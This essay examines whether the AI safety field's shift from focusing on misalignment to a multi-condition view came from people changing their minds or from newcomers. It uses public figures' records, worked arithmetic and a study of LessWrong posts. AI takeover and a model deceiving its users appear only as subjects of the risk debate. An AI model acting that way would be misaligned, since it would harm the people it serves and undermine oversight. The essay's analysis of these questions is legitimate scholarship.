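By the time of the interview he thought human-level AI might arrive within three to five years, and he was looking for neglected problems about as important as AI takeover. He gave three reasons for his choice: recent progress in AI, the great influence of early work on misalignment, which he hoped to repeat for other problems, and his training as a philosopher. Only the first is about the size of the danger, while the others are about where one more philosopher could do the most good and would hold even if misalignment were still the greatest risk.

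MacAskill therefore seems to have gone from doubting the urgency of AI to holding a multi-condition view, without a period when he thought alignment was nearly everything. His interest in what makes a surviving civilisation good also predates ChatGPT. In August 2025 he said that his Forethought essays on the subject had been about eight years in the making. He has not dropped alignment, though. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* includes work on aligning AI's values alongside the governance of superintelligence, rights for AI systems and decisions about space.

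Christiano joined the debate later than Yudkowsky and Bostrom and disagreed with part of their case early on. MIRI prioritized the problem of how a machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself, but in 2014 Christiano argued that this problem didn't need separate treatment. His published estimates of the danger have since risen, though they don't all measure the same thing, and they give no sign that he came to see alignment as less important. In 2019 he was already treating coping with AI's effects as a task separate from alignment. His record fits Ngo's first explanation quite well, because he took the original problem seriously but rejected some of the founders' premises.

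Bostrom's record mostly shows a change in emphasis. His 2014 book already covered several dangers besides misalignment, but more briefly. In an interview, Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he compared humanity to a school bus full of quarrelling children speeding down a mountain road with no driver. The comparison is about coordination and would apply even if every machine were obedient. When another interviewer introduced his work as a warning about self-improving machines, he replied that this was one of several scenarios and that there were other problems to worry about. He later wrote about technologies that might let anyone with basic biological training kill millions and, with Shulman, about the interests of digital minds.

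None of the four appears to have written that he once thought alignment would be enough and later changed his mind. Yudkowsky isn't an example either, since MIRI's turn to policy changed his remedy but not his diagnosis. This is evidence against a large role for the second of Ngo's explanations, at least among the best-known people. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because most researchers never publish an account of what they used to believe, and someone whose emphasis shifts a little each year may not notice a change worth announcing.

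### What the totals can show

The field's growth makes the question hard to answer, as an example with invented opinions shows. Suppose 120 of a field's 400 people (30%) hold the multi-condition view. The field then grows to 1,100 people, roughly its estimated growth from 2022 to 2025 based on McAleese's counts, and nobody leaves. If 200 of the original 400 (50%) and 490 of the 700 entrants (70%) now hold the view, its overall share has risen to 62.7% (690 of 1,100).

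The share has risen from 30% to 62.7%. If the entrants had held the same views as the incumbents, it would have risen only to 50%, so 20 of the 32.7 percentage points come from incumbents changing their minds. The other 12.7 come from the entrants, among whom the share is higher.

This division depends on the order of the calculation. If the entrants arrive first, while the incumbents are still at 30%, the total is 610 out of 1,100, or 55.5%, a rise of 25.5 points. When 80 incumbents then change their minds, they add only 7.3 points, because incumbents are now little more than a third of the field. Changed minds therefore account for 20 points in the first calculation and 7.3 in the second, although the people and their opinions are identical. The first measures how far opinion would have moved without newcomers whose views differed, and the second measures how much lower the final share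 would be if the incumbents had never changed their minds.

Even this much is possible only because the example gives the opinions of each group separately. An observer who knows only the totals can't distinguish any of these cases:

| What happened | Incumbents with the view (of 400) | Entrants with the view (of 700) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbents moved and entrants were further along | 200 (50%) | 490 (70%) | 690 (62.7%) |
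| Incumbents never moved | 120 (30%) | 570 (81.4%) | 690 (62.7%) |
| Entrants matched the incumbents | 251 (62.7%) | 439 (62.7%) | 690 (62.7%) |

The totals are compatible with any split of opinion among the 400 incumbents. If all of them had adopted the multi-condition view, 290 of the 700 entrants would be enough to reach 690, and if all of them had abandoned it, 690 entrants would have to hold it. At least 41% of the entrants must therefore hold the view, but the totals don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

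Departures would make the cause of a shift in opinion even harder to identify. If 100 of the original 400 people left, and all of them thought alignment was nearly everything, the share who thought otherwise would rise from 30% to 40% before anyone else joined or reconsidered. A survey that re-interviewed only people still in the field would miss this.

### Arguments and events that bring people in

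The arithmetic separates changed minds from new people, but a new argument can also bring new people into the field. In the case where no incumbents changed their minds, suppose that 300 of the 570 entrants with a multi-condition view joined only because they had read about AI and war or dictatorship. Without them the field would have 800 members, 390 of whom would hold the view, or about 49%. The argument would have raised the share by about 14 points through a composition effect, without changing anyone's opinion on whether alignment is enough.

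The arguments recruits hear first may also matter. In another online discussion, from about the same time as Ngo's exchange with Dai, participants considered how a group comes to agree with its own arguments. People who find the first few arguments unconvincing usually lose interest and leave, so most of those who know the subject well were persuaded by those first few. One participant thought prominent writers on AI risk relied too much on a single line of argument, such as a fast takeoff, and didn't make clear enough that things could go wrong in several independent ways.

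Suppose 1,000 students hear only the argument about a misaligned superintelligence, and it persuades 100 of them to stay. A few years later, another 1,000 students hear that argument and one about dictatorship. The first again persuades 100, and the second persuades 100 others who would otherwise have left. Half of the 200 who stay this time do so for a reason other than misaligned AI. Students in both years would have reacted to each argument in the same way, so the membership changed only because the community changed what it emphasised.

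Events can affect newcomers and people already in the field at the same time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a likely example, because it drew many people into the subject and gave everyone a system they could actually misuse. *From Paperclips to Bombs* examined how discussion on the forum LessWrong changed from a year before the release to a year after. Its dataset has 901 posts by 454 authors, and the analysis classified 884 of the posts.

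The researchers first read a sample of posts closely and found two ways of writing about risk. Posts they called "abstract" discussed future disasters in theory, such as a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips. Posts they called "tangible" covered dangers from existing systems, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. The researchers then wrote 32 typical sentences for each type and used a language model to measure how closely every post resembled them. The best match made up 70% of a post's score and the average match 30%. To check the results, three people classified each of 40 posts by hand.

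The forum's attention shifted towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and shifted further, though less strongly, after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The researchers found that most authors wrote about both kinds of risk rather than splitting into two camps, and concluded that the community as a whole had rebalanced its attention. This fits a change of emphasis better than a takeover by newcomers with different beliefs.

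It doesn't rule out newcomers as an explanation, though. The average author wrote only about two posts in the two years, so there is little to compare from the same person before and after the release. The two categories, tangible and abstract, also don't match the two views in this debate. A post about a present-day model that deceives its users would probably count as tangible even if its author thinks misalignment is the only serious danger, and a philosophical post about a permanent world dictatorship might count as abstract. The researchers chose only posts with the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment", so they may have missed discussion of politics that writers tagged differently.

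ChatGPT can't explain the beginning of the shift, because it came out four years after Dafoe's agenda and three years after Georgetown's policy centre was founded. It probably made the later growth faster and harder to interpret. If the same event convinces someone already in the field that misuse is urgent and persuades a lawyer to join the same month, we learn very little about either of them by comparing average views before and after.

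### Were people looking for reasons?

Ngo's warning about motivated reasoning has two versions. In the passage Dai quoted, Ngo treats the growing number of arguments as evidence against their quality, and seems to accuse individuals of changing their reasons. The version now on his blog calls that evidence weak and refers to the conclusions of a whole field. The difference matters because a person who changes reasons to save a belief is rationalising, while a field can acquire new reasons because new people join it.

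Dai also defended the arguments by saying they had changed no more than he would expect if AI safety really were important, since any active field revises its ideas. Ngo replied that this did not fully cancel the evidence. He had found more changes than he previously thought, and this had lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

A small calculation illustrates both arguments. Suppose someone is 80% confident that AI safety is as important as the field claims. They think there is a 50% chance of seeing this much change in the arguments if the field is right, and a 70% chance if it is wrong. Seeing the change lowers their odds from 4:1 to about 2.9:1, and their confidence to 74%. Dai's point concerns only the 50%. Even if such a change is quite likely in an important field, it counts against the field's importance if it is more likely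 in an unimportant one. The effect is small, though, and disappears if the two chances are equal.

A sceptic in the other discussion went further, arguing that newcomers should have repeated or refined the old arguments if those were convincing, so the fact that they made different ones suggests they found the old ones unconvincing. The reply was that a researcher who writes about a problem missing from *Superintelligence* hasn't shown that anything in the book is false. Researchers get little credit for repeating what others have established, and they write about open questions. Another participant argued that the field might have had to work through its early assumptions before anyone could see what was wrong with them.

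Someone who loses confidence in an argument can reasonably keep its conclusion. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay suggested that many people who worried about a sudden jump in capability may never have thought it likely. If someone gives the jump a 20% chance, and a catastrophe a 50% chance if it happens, the risk is 10%. If they later halve the chance of a jump, the risk is still 5%, which most people would consider more than enough reason to keep working, even without a new argument. But a conclusion that people can keep after losing so much confidence in its premises is hard to test, which is part of why critics are suspicious.

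The charge of replacing a failed argument applies more to some people with a multi-condition view than to others. A political scientist who feared great-power war before hearing about superintelligence had no failed argument to replace. If the community came to include many such people, their agreement is more reassuring than agreement from people who had a position to defend. The charge is more serious for someone who joined because of the classic argument, lost confidence in it, and then found that misuse or dictatorship gave just as strong a reason to stay. One check is whether that person's estimate of the total risk fell. If a sudden jump in AI capabilities accounted for 8 percentage points of a 10% estimate and now seems half as likely, the total should fall to 6%, unless the person has learned something new about the other dangers.
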